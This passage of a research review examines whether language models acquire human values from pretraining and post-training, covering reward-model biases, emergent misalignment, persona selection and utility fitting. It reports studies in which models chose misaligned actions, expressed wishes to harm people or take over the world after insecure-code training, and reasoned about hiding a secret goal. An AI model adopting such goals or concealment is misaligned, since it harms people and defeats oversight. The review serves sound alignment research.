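This is good evidence that pretraining alone teaches a model a lot about what people approve of. It also fits Wentworth's expectation that a little feedback would have a large effect, since these models needed none. For most tasks, training a base model further on its own ICM labels worked about as well as training it on human labels.

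There are two reasons to be careful with the highest scores. ETHICS has been public since 2021, before any of these models existed, and some of its common-sense cases come from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether someone behaved badly. Some of the cases, along with the verdicts, may well have been in the pretraining text. The benchmark is also easier than real moral life, because it excludes cases on which its English-speaking annotators in the United States, Canada and Britain disagreed. A model that scores 96% has learned what these annotators agree about, but it may have no good answer where people are divided, which is where it matters most whose values a model has.

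Alizadeh and colleagues also tested for social bias, using 8,094 statements that each paired one of 38 human rights with one of 213 groups of people, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Base models gave the wrong answer to 11.97% of them on average, chat models to 9.85%, and base models with ICM to 4.1%. The small difference between base and chat models is striking, given how much effort companies put into reducing bias. However, some of the errors may be accurate descriptions of the world, as when a model denies that people from North Korea have the right to a fair and public hearing. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the error rates fell in every model. The models evidently distinguish to some extent between how people are treated and how they should be treated, which shows more moral knowledge than the error rate alone suggests.

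ICM draws out one pattern that the model can follow, on claims the researchers selected, so even a high score does not show that a base model prefers what people approve of.

### Leanings that differ between base models

Preferences are harder to find in a base model than knowledge, because the model only chooses the next token. But those choices can still show a preference. The clearest example comes from reward models, which developers build from existing language models.

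In 2025, Brian Christian and others noticed that two reward models with the same developer and training data scored answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" differently. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to versions of "Freedom". Their 2026 paper, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, investigated the source of the difference.

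The researchers took ten leading open reward models, all built on Llama or Gemma, and had each one score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to each of 54 questions, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. They summarised the results using a list of 263 words that psychologists had sorted into agency words, such as "success", "skills" and "capability", and communion words, such as "love", "friends" and "relationships". On questions about the best thing, the Llama models leaned towards agency words and the Gemma models towards communion words. On questions about the worst thing, the pattern reversed, which rules out the explanation that Llama simply assigns agency words a higher probability in any context. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

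Both model families had more communion words, such as love and friendship, than agency words, such as freedom and opportunity, among their ten highest-scoring tokens. Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. The families also differed on the five moral foundations, which were tested with a list of 2,040 words. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, though, the same family ranked the words higher whether the question was about the best thing or the worst, so those results may only show which words each family tends to use.

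The ten models had different developers and different training data, so the researchers also ran their own experiment. They trained one small Llama and one small Gemma model into reward models on the same 77,000 human comparisons, with identical settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed early in training and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. In further runs on a second dataset, with between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons, the two models needed around 100,000 to become roughly similar. Even then, both still differed from a reward model built on Qwen, which leaned towards communion more strongly than Gemma did. Another pair of Llama and Gemma reward models still differed clearly after more than 630,000 comparisons, but their developers had used a method designed to preserve more of the original language model.

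These experiments used post-trained versions of Llama and Gemma, so on their own they can't show that the leaning began in pretraining. To test that, the researchers measured the probability each pretrained model gave to 82 nouns from the word list as answers to the same questions. They found the same pattern, including the reversal between best and worst. The pattern was statistically a little weaker than in the post-trained versions (an F statistic of 43.2 against 58.3), which suggests that most of the difference was already present before post-training.

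The study also has a neat way of asking what separates two models without choosing a word list first. When developers train a language model against a reward model, the ideal result multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. This works backwards too. If p is the probability that one model gives a word and q the probability that another gives it, then the second model is what one would get by training the first with the reward

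r = k · log(q / p) + constant

where k is a positive number that depends on the training settings. The researchers could therefore ask which reward would turn Gemma into Llama. In practice the formula gives enormous values to junk tokens that neither model would ever say, so they weighted it by the average probability of the word:

score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

Suppose the probability of "Freedom" is 5% in Gemma and 40% in Llama. The score is 0.225 × log 8, or about 0.47. A junk token scores almost zero if its probability in Llama is one in a million, even if that is a thousand times its probability in Gemma.

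With the real models, "Freedom" scored highest of more than 85,000 tokens, at 0.504. "Love" scored second lowest, at −0.386, just above a formatting mark. The researchers repeated this for 21 pairs of post-trained Llama and Gemma models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pair, and the gap tended to grow with model size. A shrinking gap would have been a reason to expect better models to converge on the same values.

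This result gives mixed support to the claim that human text gives models human values. People value both love and freedom, so each leaning is humanlike. But two companies trained models on vast amounts of human writing and got measurably different priorities, so models don't seem to pick up a single set of values by default, at least at this level of detail. One-word answers are also limited evidence of how a model behaves, and the study did not test whether an assistant built on Llama gives people more freedom than one built on Gemma.

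### What a base model expects of an AI

Tice and colleagues could go further because they controlled the pretraining text themselves. One of their models behaved better after training on documents about well-behaved AIs, but the significance of this result depends on what those documents contained.

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 scenarios based on writing about AI safety. In one, an AI is designing its successor and must decide whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly to its own. For each of 2,671 scenarios, other language models then wrote thousands of documents, such as news articles, research papers and science fiction, in which an AI faced a similar situation and chose well or badly. The two versions together added about 11 billion tokens of text. A model that has read nearly 3,000 documents about an AI in a particular dilemma is heavily prepared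 for a question about what an AI would do in it.

The other 1,503 scenarios came from textbooks, and the researchers wrote no documents for them. They are the fairer test:

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices, scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about AIs misbehaving | 51% | 40% |
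| Added documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good examples worked just as well on scenarios that the documents had not covered, but the bad examples had no effect there. Tice and colleagues describe their results as evidence that models fulfil the expectations in their training documents, whether good or bad. The evidence is strong for good expectations, but for bad ones it consists of a rise from 45% to 51% on coached questions and the improvement when the researchers removed discussion of AI. That removal was broad, taking out about 9% of the pretraining documents, including ones about evil non-human characters such as HAL 9000, and the researchers replaced them with repeats of other documents.

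The figures for ordinary text are also hard to interpret, because there were only two options. A model that chose at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, and so would one that always chose the first option, because the researchers averaged over both orders. Neither would produce a result of 6% or 9%. The 45%, however, could mean either that ordinary text had taught the model that AIs misbehave nearly half the time, or that it had taught the model little about these dilemmas. The second reading is plausible for a model this small, which got only 53% on a standard four-option test of knowledge even after post-training.

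Some of the difference survived post-training, as the earlier comparison of 34% with 9% showed, but some results were unexpected. The model that had read about misbehaving AIs ended up better than the one that had read ordinary text. Drawing on other work, the researchers suggest that a model with a clear idea of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. The model that had read about well-behaved AIs became slightly worse. The researchers suspect this was because their post-training safety examples were mostly about refusing harmful requests and had little to do with deception or seeking power.

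The researchers also tried adding the good documents only during the last 1% of base training, using about a tenth as much added text. After post-training, that model chose misaligned actions 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained with the documents from the start. All of the versions with good documents scored two to four percentage points lower on average across seven tests of general ability.

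This is encouraging for efforts to make models safer, but it counts against alignment by default. With ordinary web text, which is the default, the model picked the misaligned action close to half the time. The good result came from millions of documents that researchers had commissioned for the purpose, a special method that developers shouldn't need according to alignment by default. The effect of the late additions also suggests that a model's expectations about AI systems depend on a small amount of text about AI, and are fairly easy to change without changing what it has learned about people.

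### Why opinion surveys fail on base models

Before training three base models further, Liu and colleagues tested their values with American opinion survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans, graduates and non-graduates, or evangelical Protestants and everyone else tend to disagree. Each question had two to five numbered options, and the model's answer was the number to which it assigned the highest probability.

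All three models nearly always picked the first option. Qwen3-8B-Base picked it on 94.9% to 100% of the questions, depending on the set. Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B picked it on every question in five of the six sets and on 98.7% of the questions in the other.

| Questions that divide people by | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B-Base | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party (two sets of 100) | 100%, 100% | 100%, 96.0% | 100%, 100% |
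| Education (two sets of 78) | 100%, 98.7% | 100%, 94.9% | 100%, 98.7% |
| Religion (two sets of 52) | 100%, 100% | 100%, 96.2% | 100%, 100% |

A careless researcher could easily mistake this for evidence of the model's values. If the first option happened to match the Democratic majority on 60 of 100 questions, the base model would appear to lean 60% Democratic. Reversing the order of the options might change that result. Liu and colleagues conclude that these answers "cannot be interpreted as value preferences" and exclude them from their analysis.

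The method failed, but that doesn't show there is nothing to find. Llama-3.1-8B is also one of the models from which Alizadeh and colleagues drew moral judgements that matched people's at least 81% of the time. Looking only at the most probable number is crude, because a model might always give "1" the highest probability but give it slightly less when the first option is abhorrent. Averaging over different orders of the options, as Tice and colleagues did, cancels a preference for the first position. Comparing the probabilities of whole words avoids numbered options. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* used a questionnaire with numbered ratings, but the researchers averaged all the ratings, weighted by probability, and based their conclusions on how that average changed when they altered the model's activity. That makes their results more trustworthy than those of a plain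 survey, though it would still be unwise to draw conclusions from how high or low a base model's ratings are.

### Many possible speakers

A person who answers "1" to every question on a survey is probably not paying attention. A base model is doing what it learned to do, which is to continue a document, and a numbered list of options gives it little idea of who is supposed to be answering. The simulator view suggests a way to make this more exact. As a simplification, suppose that a model first guesses what kind of speaker k is producing the text x, and then predicts what that speaker would say next:

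p(y | x) = Σ p(k | x) · p(y | k, x), summed over speakers k

The formula helps to separate things that the word "values" combines, although no model keeps an actual list of speakers. The last term is knowledge of what a nurse, a fraudster or a crowdworker judging someone's manners would say. ICM works so well because each labelled claim makes it clearer that the speaker is someone giving ordinary moral verdicts. The documents that Tice and colleagues added changed the last term for one speaker, the AI assistant. A leaning appears when the text gives almost no information about who is speaking, as with a bare question about the greatest thing ever, and the model relies on whichever speakers it finds most likely. For Llama, those speakers are apparently a little more inclined to say "Freedom".

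On this picture, a base model has extensive knowledge of human values and some leanings of its own, but it doesn't choose consistently by any value, because a different opening can bring out a speaker who rejects it. This falls short of what alignment by default requires. The leanings may also only reflect which speakers are most likely. If Gemma's preference for communion persisted when Gemma wrote as a fraudster or a tyrant, it would look much more like a value of the model itself, and developers would have more reason to care which base model they started from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* didn't set up any particular speaker for its questions, so its results can't settle which explanation is right.

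## What later training adds, selects or removes

A base model can write as many different speakers, and post-training makes it answer as one of them, the assistant, nearly every time. Post-training might select a character that the model already learned in pretraining, such as a patient and honest expert, or it might add values that the base model never had.

These two accounts are hard to tell apart because both predict the most obvious result, that a model trained on answers favouring immigration will come to favour immigration. They differ on subjects the examples don't cover. If post-training selects a character, a narrow set of examples should change the model's answers on those subjects too, and the new answers should fit together as one person's views would. The change should be mostly limited to the subjects in the examples if post-training writes values in.

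### When a model's stances change

Bhatia and colleagues tracked models' stances through post-training by saving copies of each model at regular intervals. They took their questions from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts written by people in 75 countries. After removing the purely factual prompts, they kept 550, with 50 on each of eleven topics such as immigration and abortion. Each saved copy answered every question five times, and GPT-4o classified the stance of each answer. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92%.

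The drift in a stance s is the change in its average probability over a stage of training:

M(s) = v(s) after the stage − v(s) before it

The researchers also recorded how much of the stage had passed before the stance came close to its highest or lowest point.

SFT moved the models quickly. When a Llama model with 3 billion parameters was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. When the same base model was trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, its probability of a neutral answer rose by only 0.01, while that of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. Each model shifted toward the stance most common in its training data. On the topics tested, 72.3% of the sampled WildChat data was neutral, while 67% of the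 Alpaca data was supportive. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, and neither was meant to teach opinions.

The neutrality is a good candidate for a value that post-training adds. It probably came from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had already trained to avoid taking sides, so the Llama model was copying OpenAI's post-training more than drawing on human text. But a base model can also imitate a cautious official who never takes sides, and the experiment can't show whether SFT taught the Llama model this manner or selected it from what the model could already do.

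Preference optimisation, the stage in which a model learns from comparisons between answers, had less effect. The researchers tried PPO (the reinforcement learning step in many versions of RLHF), DPO, and SimPO (a simpler relative of DPO that doesn't need a reference copy of the earlier model). They describe the effect on two popular datasets as minimal or nil, but this slightly understates it. On one of the datasets, support on climate change rose by 0.20 under PPO and 0.27 under SimPO. Most of the other changes they list were much smaller.

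One reason is that the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually take the same stance and differ in length or tone. To test the methods with a clearer signal, the researchers had another model write opposing answers to 9,453 prompts. The supportive answer was preferred in one version of the data and rejected in the other. On immigration, PPO still barely moved the 3-billion-parameter Llama model (0.00 in one version and −0.02 in the other). DPO produced a drift of 0.53 towards support, which the model already favoured, but moved it only part of the way towards opposition when the data favoured opposition. SimPO's drift towards support was 0.15.

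PPO's caution is built into what it maximises:

average reward − β × KL(current model ‖ model after SFT)

The KL term measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved since SFT, and β sets the size of the penalty for that movement. When the researchers lowered β, the stances drifted further. The values that SFT instils therefore look durable partly because developers choose settings that preserve them.

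### Training on a known mixture of opinions

Bhatia and colleagues had to estimate which opinions their SFT data contained, whereas Liu and colleagues controlled the mixture themselves. Liu's team combined two groups' answers to survey questions from OpinionQA, such as those of Democrats and Republicans. They made eleven mixtures, raising the first group's share, p, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They trained on 25 paraphrases of each question in one half of the set and held back the other half. They trained three base models in five ways: SFT alone, or SFT followed by DPO, by GRPO, or by both in either order. In the main experiment, every stage before the last used a balanced mixture.

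Let n₁ and n₂ be the number of questions on which the trained model gives the first and second group's majority answer. The agreement score is

Agr = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

and the amplification score is Agr − p when p is above one half, or p − Agr when p is below it. A positive score means that the model is more one-sided than its training data.

In one real case, Llama-3.1-8B went through supervised fine-tuning on data in which 60% of the answers were Democratic and 40% Republican. It then gave Democratic answers to about 72 of the 100 questions covered in training, for an agreement score of 0.72. The amplification was 0.72 − 0.60 = 0.12. When 40% of the training answers were Democratic, the score was 0.26, an amplification of 0.14 toward Republican answers.

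The table averages their amplification scores, in percentage points, over the three models and three pairs of groups.

| Training path | Questions covered in training | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

On the covered questions, models exaggerated the majority opinion in 44 of the 45 combinations of path, model and pair of groups. This held when the researchers added five times as many general knowledge questions to the SFT data, and when they started from models that companies had already post-trained. The exaggeration largely disappeared when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, though the model still followed the mixture.

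Some of the amplification arises because the researchers counted only the model's most probable answer to each question. A model that gave the Democratic answer a probability of 60% on every question would have learned the mixture perfectly, but it would be counted as answering Democratic every time. When the researchers used the full probabilities instead, amplification fell on all five paths, most of all for SFT, but did not disappear.

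The other questions are a better test of the two accounts, because a model that had learned to play a Democrat should give Democratic answers even to questions it never saw in training. The models moved in that direction, but less than the mixture itself did in 43 of the 45 combinations. This is modest support for selection at best, because another result suggests that the models learned something cruder than a political outlook. Reversing the order of the options usually reversed the effect of the mixture too. Survey options often run from one extreme to the other, and on the covered religion questions one group's majority answer had the higher number 67% of the time. A model could therefore do fairly well by learning to prefer high numbers, without learning a religious outlook.

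Preferences also passed from one model to another through data unrelated to opinions. The researchers had their partisan models answer 5,000 questions at a time from standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and common sense, then trained smaller models on the answers. A small model whose teacher leaned towards one group ended up slightly closer to that group than one whose teacher leaned the other way. The average gap between the small models on covered questions was 1.5 to 5.6 points, compared with 62.8 points between the teachers. Developers who train on another model's answers may therefore import some of its leanings without seeing them in the data.

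### Earlier preferences beneath later ones

Liu and colleagues then tried to undo this training, starting with the eleven Llama models that had gone through SFT on the party mixtures. A second round of SFT could cancel the preference in every model, with equal agreement reached when between 40% and 60% of the new answers were Democratic. DPO on balanced data left the models close to where they had been. It brought a strongly partisan model back to the middle only when a clear majority of the data came from the other side. When DPO and then GRPO followed SFT, no mixture brought four of the eleven Llama models or eight of the eleven OLMo models to equal agreement.

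Two models with the same score can also differ in how easily they change, which an ordinary survey would not reveal. The flip rate is the share of a model's answers for its preferred side that switch to the other side under some intervention. Some Llama models went through three training stages and ended up Democratic. After further training on 40 examples with Republican answers, the flip rate was 28% for models that had been Democratic from the start and 83% for those that had been Republican after the first stage. Some of the earlier Republican preference evidently remained and could be brought back with a little training, which is a reason to doubt that later training simply overwrites what came before.

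### Compassion that helpfulness training reduced

The partisan models learned opinions during post-training. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested whether a value learned earlier would survive post-training. They started with a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had been trained on 3,000 synthetic texts expressing compassion for animals. This was done in mid-training, a stage between general pretraining and post-training. They then trained copies of this model on either general helpfulness or programming, and another model graded the copies' answers to 30 English questions from ANIMA, a benchmark of moral reasoning about animals. The mid-trained model scored 60.2% before this later training.

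| Later training | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| General helpfulness | 35.7% | 15.4% |
| Programming | 65.2% | 30.3% |

One question came from a farmer who was thinking of culling wild horses on his land. The model with helpfulness SFT recommended culling and fencing, and gave a cost per head. The model with programming SFT also listed culling as an option, but it raised the ethical difficulties and suggested fertility control and rehoming. The loss also appeared in other languages, though all the training data was in English. On questions in those languages, the model scored 38.6% before SFT, 22.9% after helpfulness SFT and 48.6% after programming SFT.

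The researchers conclude that helpfulness training wears away values that its examples don't mention. The SFT result is consistent with that, but helpfulness SFT may have made the model worse overall. On the benchmark's control questions, the model scored 56% before SFT, 22% after helpfulness SFT and 78% after programming SFT. The helpfulness dataset also has known errors, and the study didn't test a third kind of training, so it can't show whether helpfulness data is unusually harmful or programming data unusually protective. A broader test of moral reasoning gave unstable results. The gap between the two SFT models on the same 67 English questions was 25.5 points in one run and 2.8 in another. With GRPO, compassion fell sharply even after training on programming, and the two GRPO models used different reward models, so they differed in more than the subject of their training.

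Seawell and colleagues also raise the possibility that training suppressed the compassion without destroying it. On the selection account, training on the helpfulness examples would have selected a brisk adviser who answers the question and adds nothing. If so, a different prompt might bring the compassion back, though the researchers didn't try this.

### Whether models spring back towards pretraining

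If later training can suppress a value without removing it, the values from pretraining may also survive after a model learns to behave like an assistant. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that these values do survive and that models tend to return to them, a tendency they call elasticity.

Their argument starts from the fact that predicting text and compressing it are the same task, since a good predictor can encode likely text in few bits. A model with limited capacity that has to compress several datasets at once does best overall by favouring the largest. Suppose that a model has learned from a huge pretraining set and a small alignment set, and then receives a little training on something else. The theory implies that its fit to each of the original datasets worsens in inverse proportion to its size:

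(size of dataset) × (loss of fit to that dataset) ≈ the same for both

The researchers compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further. Tice and colleagues trained a small model on nearly 140 times as much pretraining data as SFT data, so the theory implies that further training would damage its fit to the SFT data nearly 140 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data.

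The derivation assumes the model learned from all the datasets together. In practice, developers train on them one after another, and the last dataset often influences the model out of proportion to its size. The theory therefore depends heavily on the experiments.

In one experiment, researchers saved three copies of a model at successive points in supervised fine-tuning. They then trained later copies on answers from earlier ones, and earlier copies on answers from later ones. Training later copies on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. The researchers take this to mean that models resist alignment. But the loss also depends on how predictable the target answers are, and the earlier copies' answers may have been easier to predict. Some of the differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721.

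In the second experiment, the researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, which were either favourable film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. The models with more positive training did better at first, but their scores fell faster once the negative training began and ended up lower. Scores also fell faster in larger models and in those with more pretraining. The fall then levelled off, which the researchers interpret as the model nearing its pretrained behaviour. That is plausible, but training on unsafe answers also teaches a model to be unsafe, and the fall may have levelled off because the score could not go much lower.

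*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on Ji and colleagues but gives the content of the new data a larger role. It argues that reversion comes mainly from examples where the aligned model's own predictions differ most from the answers it is being taught. This fits the other evidence better than elasticity alone does. The compassion texts in *Helpfulness Hurts* were a very small dataset, so elasticity predicts that almost any further training should have eroded their effect, yet SFT on programming did not. And the partisan Llama models slid back towards a preference from an earlier round of post-training, rather than one from pretraining.

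### Narrow training with broad effects

The strongest evidence that post-training selects characters comes from an accidental result that the other account gives no reason to expect. In an experiment published in 2025, Betley and others further trained assistants that had already gone through post-training, using programming tasks in which the assistant's code contained security flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programmers. Some answers expressed a wish to harm people or to take over the world. Betley and others called this emergent misalignment.

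In the control experiments, models trained on secure code did not change in this way, so further training on programming was not enough to cause the change. Models trained on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes did not change either. The request gave the assistant an innocent reason to write flawed code, so what the models learned depended on what the code implied about the assistant who wrote it.

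Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), three researchers at Anthropic, explain the result in *The Persona Selection Model*. They start from the simulator view and propose that post-training refines the model's picture of one character, the Assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, they suggest asking what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt. Someone who slips security flaws into a stranger's code without being asked is less likely to be a competent and decent assistant, and more likely to be malicious. The model then answers other questions as that sort of character would.

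Bayes' rule gives a simplified version of this:

p(character | examples) ∝ p(character) × p(answers in the examples | character, prompts)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are only two possible characters, an honest assistant with a probability of 99.9% and a saboteur with 0.1%. The honest assistant leaves a serious flaw in 5% of its programs, and the saboteur in 80%. Each flawed program multiplies the odds of a saboteur by 16, so three flawed programs raise the saboteur's probability from 0.1% to about 80%. If users had asked for the flaw, both characters would have supplied it, and the odds would hardly change.

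This also explains why inoculation prompting works. Developers keep the same bad answers in the training data but change the prompts to ask for them explicitly, and the resulting model doesn't become broadly misaligned. Because the answers are the same, this result is hard to explain if training simply instills whatever the answers contain.

The explanation is weakest when applied to real models, which can take on more than two characters. Careless programmers also write insecure code, and they are far more common than saboteurs. Marks and colleagues can say after the fact that training made malice more likely, but their model doesn't give the probabilities needed to predict malice over carelessness in advance.

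Even so, the insecure programs contained nothing about ruling the world. Pretraining is by far the most likely source of that goal, since no developer trains an assistant to pursue it. The same pretraining therefore supports both a benign character and a malign one, and a narrow set of examples can move a model from one to the other. This supports the claim that developers don't have to build good values from nothing, but it complicates the case for alignment by default, because pretraining also supplies bad values that later training can bring out.

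### Rival explanations of the assistant's character

*The Persona Selection Model* also describes an experiment in which a model was trained on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. That a description of the character was enough is close to what Tice and colleagues found with documents about well-behaved AIs. In another case, the researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips." That goal is a stock example in writing about AI takeover, and it is very hard to see how Claude's post-training could have rewarded it.

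Studies of models' internals also suggest that post-training keeps most of a base model's concepts, because sparse autoencoders trained on the base model usually still work afterwards. When researchers strengthen features that respond to flattery or secrecy in human writing, the assistant flatters or conceals. Anthropic's *persona vectors* describes patterns of activity that control a model's character traits. These findings are good evidence that the assistant is built from concepts and traits learned in pretraining, but weaker evidence that its whole character existed before post-training, which could have combined old traits into a new character.

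A more ordinary explanation of humanlike behaviour is that companies train for it. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short version of the longer essay, grants "some truth" to this, since the company trains Claude to converse and respond warmly. That makes warmth poor evidence for persona selection. Better evidence comes from behaviour that no developer would want, such as when Claude told Anthropic's staff that it would deliver snacks in person "wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie."

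The main rival explanation for emergent misalignment is erosion. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* claims in its subtitle that narrow training "erodes safety alignment". On this view, training on insecure code weakens the effect of earlier safety training, and the behaviour it had suppressed returns, much as elasticity would predict. The controls rule out the simplest version, in which any further training causes the damage. An erosion account also has to explain why the models became something like a villain, when a base model with no safety training produces all kinds of speakers. But the two explanations are compatible. Training could weaken the usual assistant and strengthen a worse character at the same time, and the partisan models show that an earlier disposition can return after very little training.

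Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account explains, and they describe two extremes. At one, the language model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own, so an assistant with a good character is safe. At the other, which people in the field picture as a monster in a friendly mask, the model has its own agency and plays the Assistant only because that serves its purposes, as in Yudkowsky's actress comparison. Marks and colleagues also say that the answer may change as models grow and training methods develop. Nearly all the experiments described here used supervised fine-tuning or short runs of preference training on fairly small models, whereas frontier developers now add long reinforcement learning on tasks where success is rewarded regardless of the character that achieves it.

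## Whether models' choices fit a utility function

If post-training makes a model answer as one character nearly every time, its choices should fit together roughly as one person's would. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this on a large scale in *Utility Engineering* and concluded that "value systems emerge in LLMs in a meaningful sense". The study came mostly from the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, and the machine learning conference NeurIPS published a revised version later that year.

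The study tests whether choices are consistent using two conditions from decision theory. Preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, the chooser either prefers one or is indifferent. They are transitive if a chooser who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. When both conditions hold for a set of outcomes like the study's, there is a utility function U such that U(x) is greater than U(y) exactly when the chooser prefers x to y.

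### From forced choices to numbers

The researchers used 500 one-line outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which implied state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question 20 times, ten with the outcomes in each order.

The order in which options are presented often affects a model's choice. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever came first. It chose $10,000 over the car in both orders, and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues infer that always answering "A" is how the model expresses indifference, and they average over the two orders, which turns those answers into a 50–50 split. Averaging made the choices of many models easier to predict, which supports this reading. But it also counts a habit of picking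 the first option as indifference rather than inconsistency.

The researchers asked about 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes, or 7%. They began with random pairs, then concentrated on outcomes they had seldom compared or whose estimated utilities were close.

They fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of an outcome as a draw from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The language model picks whichever outcome has the higher draw, so

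P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into 50% and 1 into 84%. A computer adjusts the 1,000 parameters, two for each outcome, until the predicted probabilities are as close as possible to the observed ones.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the discovery of a new species has μ = 1.0 and σ = 0.6, a kayak has μ = 0.4 and σ = 0.8, and a government shutdown has μ = −0.5 and σ = 0.6. The language model should then choose the species over the kayak with probability Φ(0.6/1.0), or 73%, and the kayak over the shutdown with probability Φ(0.9/1.0), or 82%. If it actually chose the species over the kayak in 16 of 20 answers, fitting would move those two means slightly further apart, as far as the other comparisons allowed.

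The fit also predicts that the model will choose the species over the shutdown with probability Φ(1.5/0.85), or 96%, even if nobody has asked the model about that pair. The researchers then ask about the pair, and the prediction is correct if the model chooses the species more than half the time. The fit's accuracy is the share of such held-out pairs, drawn at random, that it predicts correctly.

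### How consistent the choices were

For comparison, the researchers ran the same procedure on a program that answered "A" or "B" at random.

| Measure | Random answers | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of answers for the favoured option | 58.7% | 90.3% |
| Held-out choices predicted correctly | 50.3% | 92.0% |
| Logarithm of the probability of a cycle | −0.484 | −1.61 |

A cycle is a set of three outcomes where the model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Mazeika and colleagues write that cycles drop below 1% for the largest models, but their graph shows a higher rate for GPT-4o. The graph uses base-10 logarithms, so GPT-4o's value of −1.61 means a probability of about 2.5%. The random program's −0.484 means 33%, which is reasonably close to the 25% that three coin flips would produce, whereas natural logarithms would give an implausible 62%. The lowest mark on the graph's scale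 is −2, which is exactly 1%, so "below 1%" could be true only of a model at the very bottom of the graph. Cycles are still rare in GPT-4o, but more than twice as common as the text implies.

Consistency rose with general ability. Across models, the fit's accuracy had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. More capable models also came closer to treating a gamble as worth the average utility of its possible results. Under this rule, an even chance of $100 or nothing has a utility halfway between that of $100 and that of nothing.

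The 92% is less impressive than it looks, because most random pairs are easy. Any model that roughly separates good outcomes from bad will choose a kayak over an asteroid strike, and a ranking will predict that choice. The held-out pairs also contain only outcomes that were already ranked using other comparisons, so the test shows that the ranking extends to new pairs of those outcomes, but not whether it extends to new outcomes.

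Mazeika and colleagues also looked for the utilities inside the models. They trained linear probes to predict the mean and variance of an outcome's utility from the model's activity while it read that outcome alone. The probes predicted choices at close to chance for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, but nearly as well as the fitted utilities did for one with 70 billion. Larger models evidently have information about how desirable an outcome is before they see the alternative. But a probe would also find this information in a model that merely recognised which events people welcome, so it cannot show that the model uses the information to choose. Researchers had better evidence of use when they added moral directions to models' activity and the questionnaire ratings changed.

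### Tests on newer models

Later work supports the method in one respect. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted Thurstonian utilities to the forced choices of seven models, and saving more members of the same species, religion or country almost always had a higher utility than saving fewer.

The evidence that more capable models choose more consistently is weaker. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) compared 20 models and found that cycles became rarer as ability rose, with a correlation of −0.67 on choices involving Quora questions. Leaving out models that strongly favoured one answer position weakened this only to −0.60, but the rank correlation weakened to −0.43, which could be due to chance with 14 models. On GDPval, a set of professional tasks, the correlation without those models was −0.25. Part of the apparent growth in consistency may therefore come from weak models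 that pick the same position regardless of content.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) had models choose between investment portfolios. Their choices were transitive between 95.7% and 100% of the time. However, all but one of the open models favoured the first option. Models also violated the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding a third option should not change how a chooser weighs the original two. Questions with only two options can't detect this violation.

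Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested what Mazeika's team had not, whether preferences extend sensibly to new outcomes. They took 100 of the original outcomes and wrote three better and three worse versions of each, making a ladder of seven steps. An outcome about religious freedom, say, might range from a total ban on worship to full legal protection. They then compared every step with 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each. As a ladder's outcome improves, a consistent model should choose it over a given rival at least as often as before. Ajayi and colleagues counted how many of these seven-step sequences never went down:

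| Model | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
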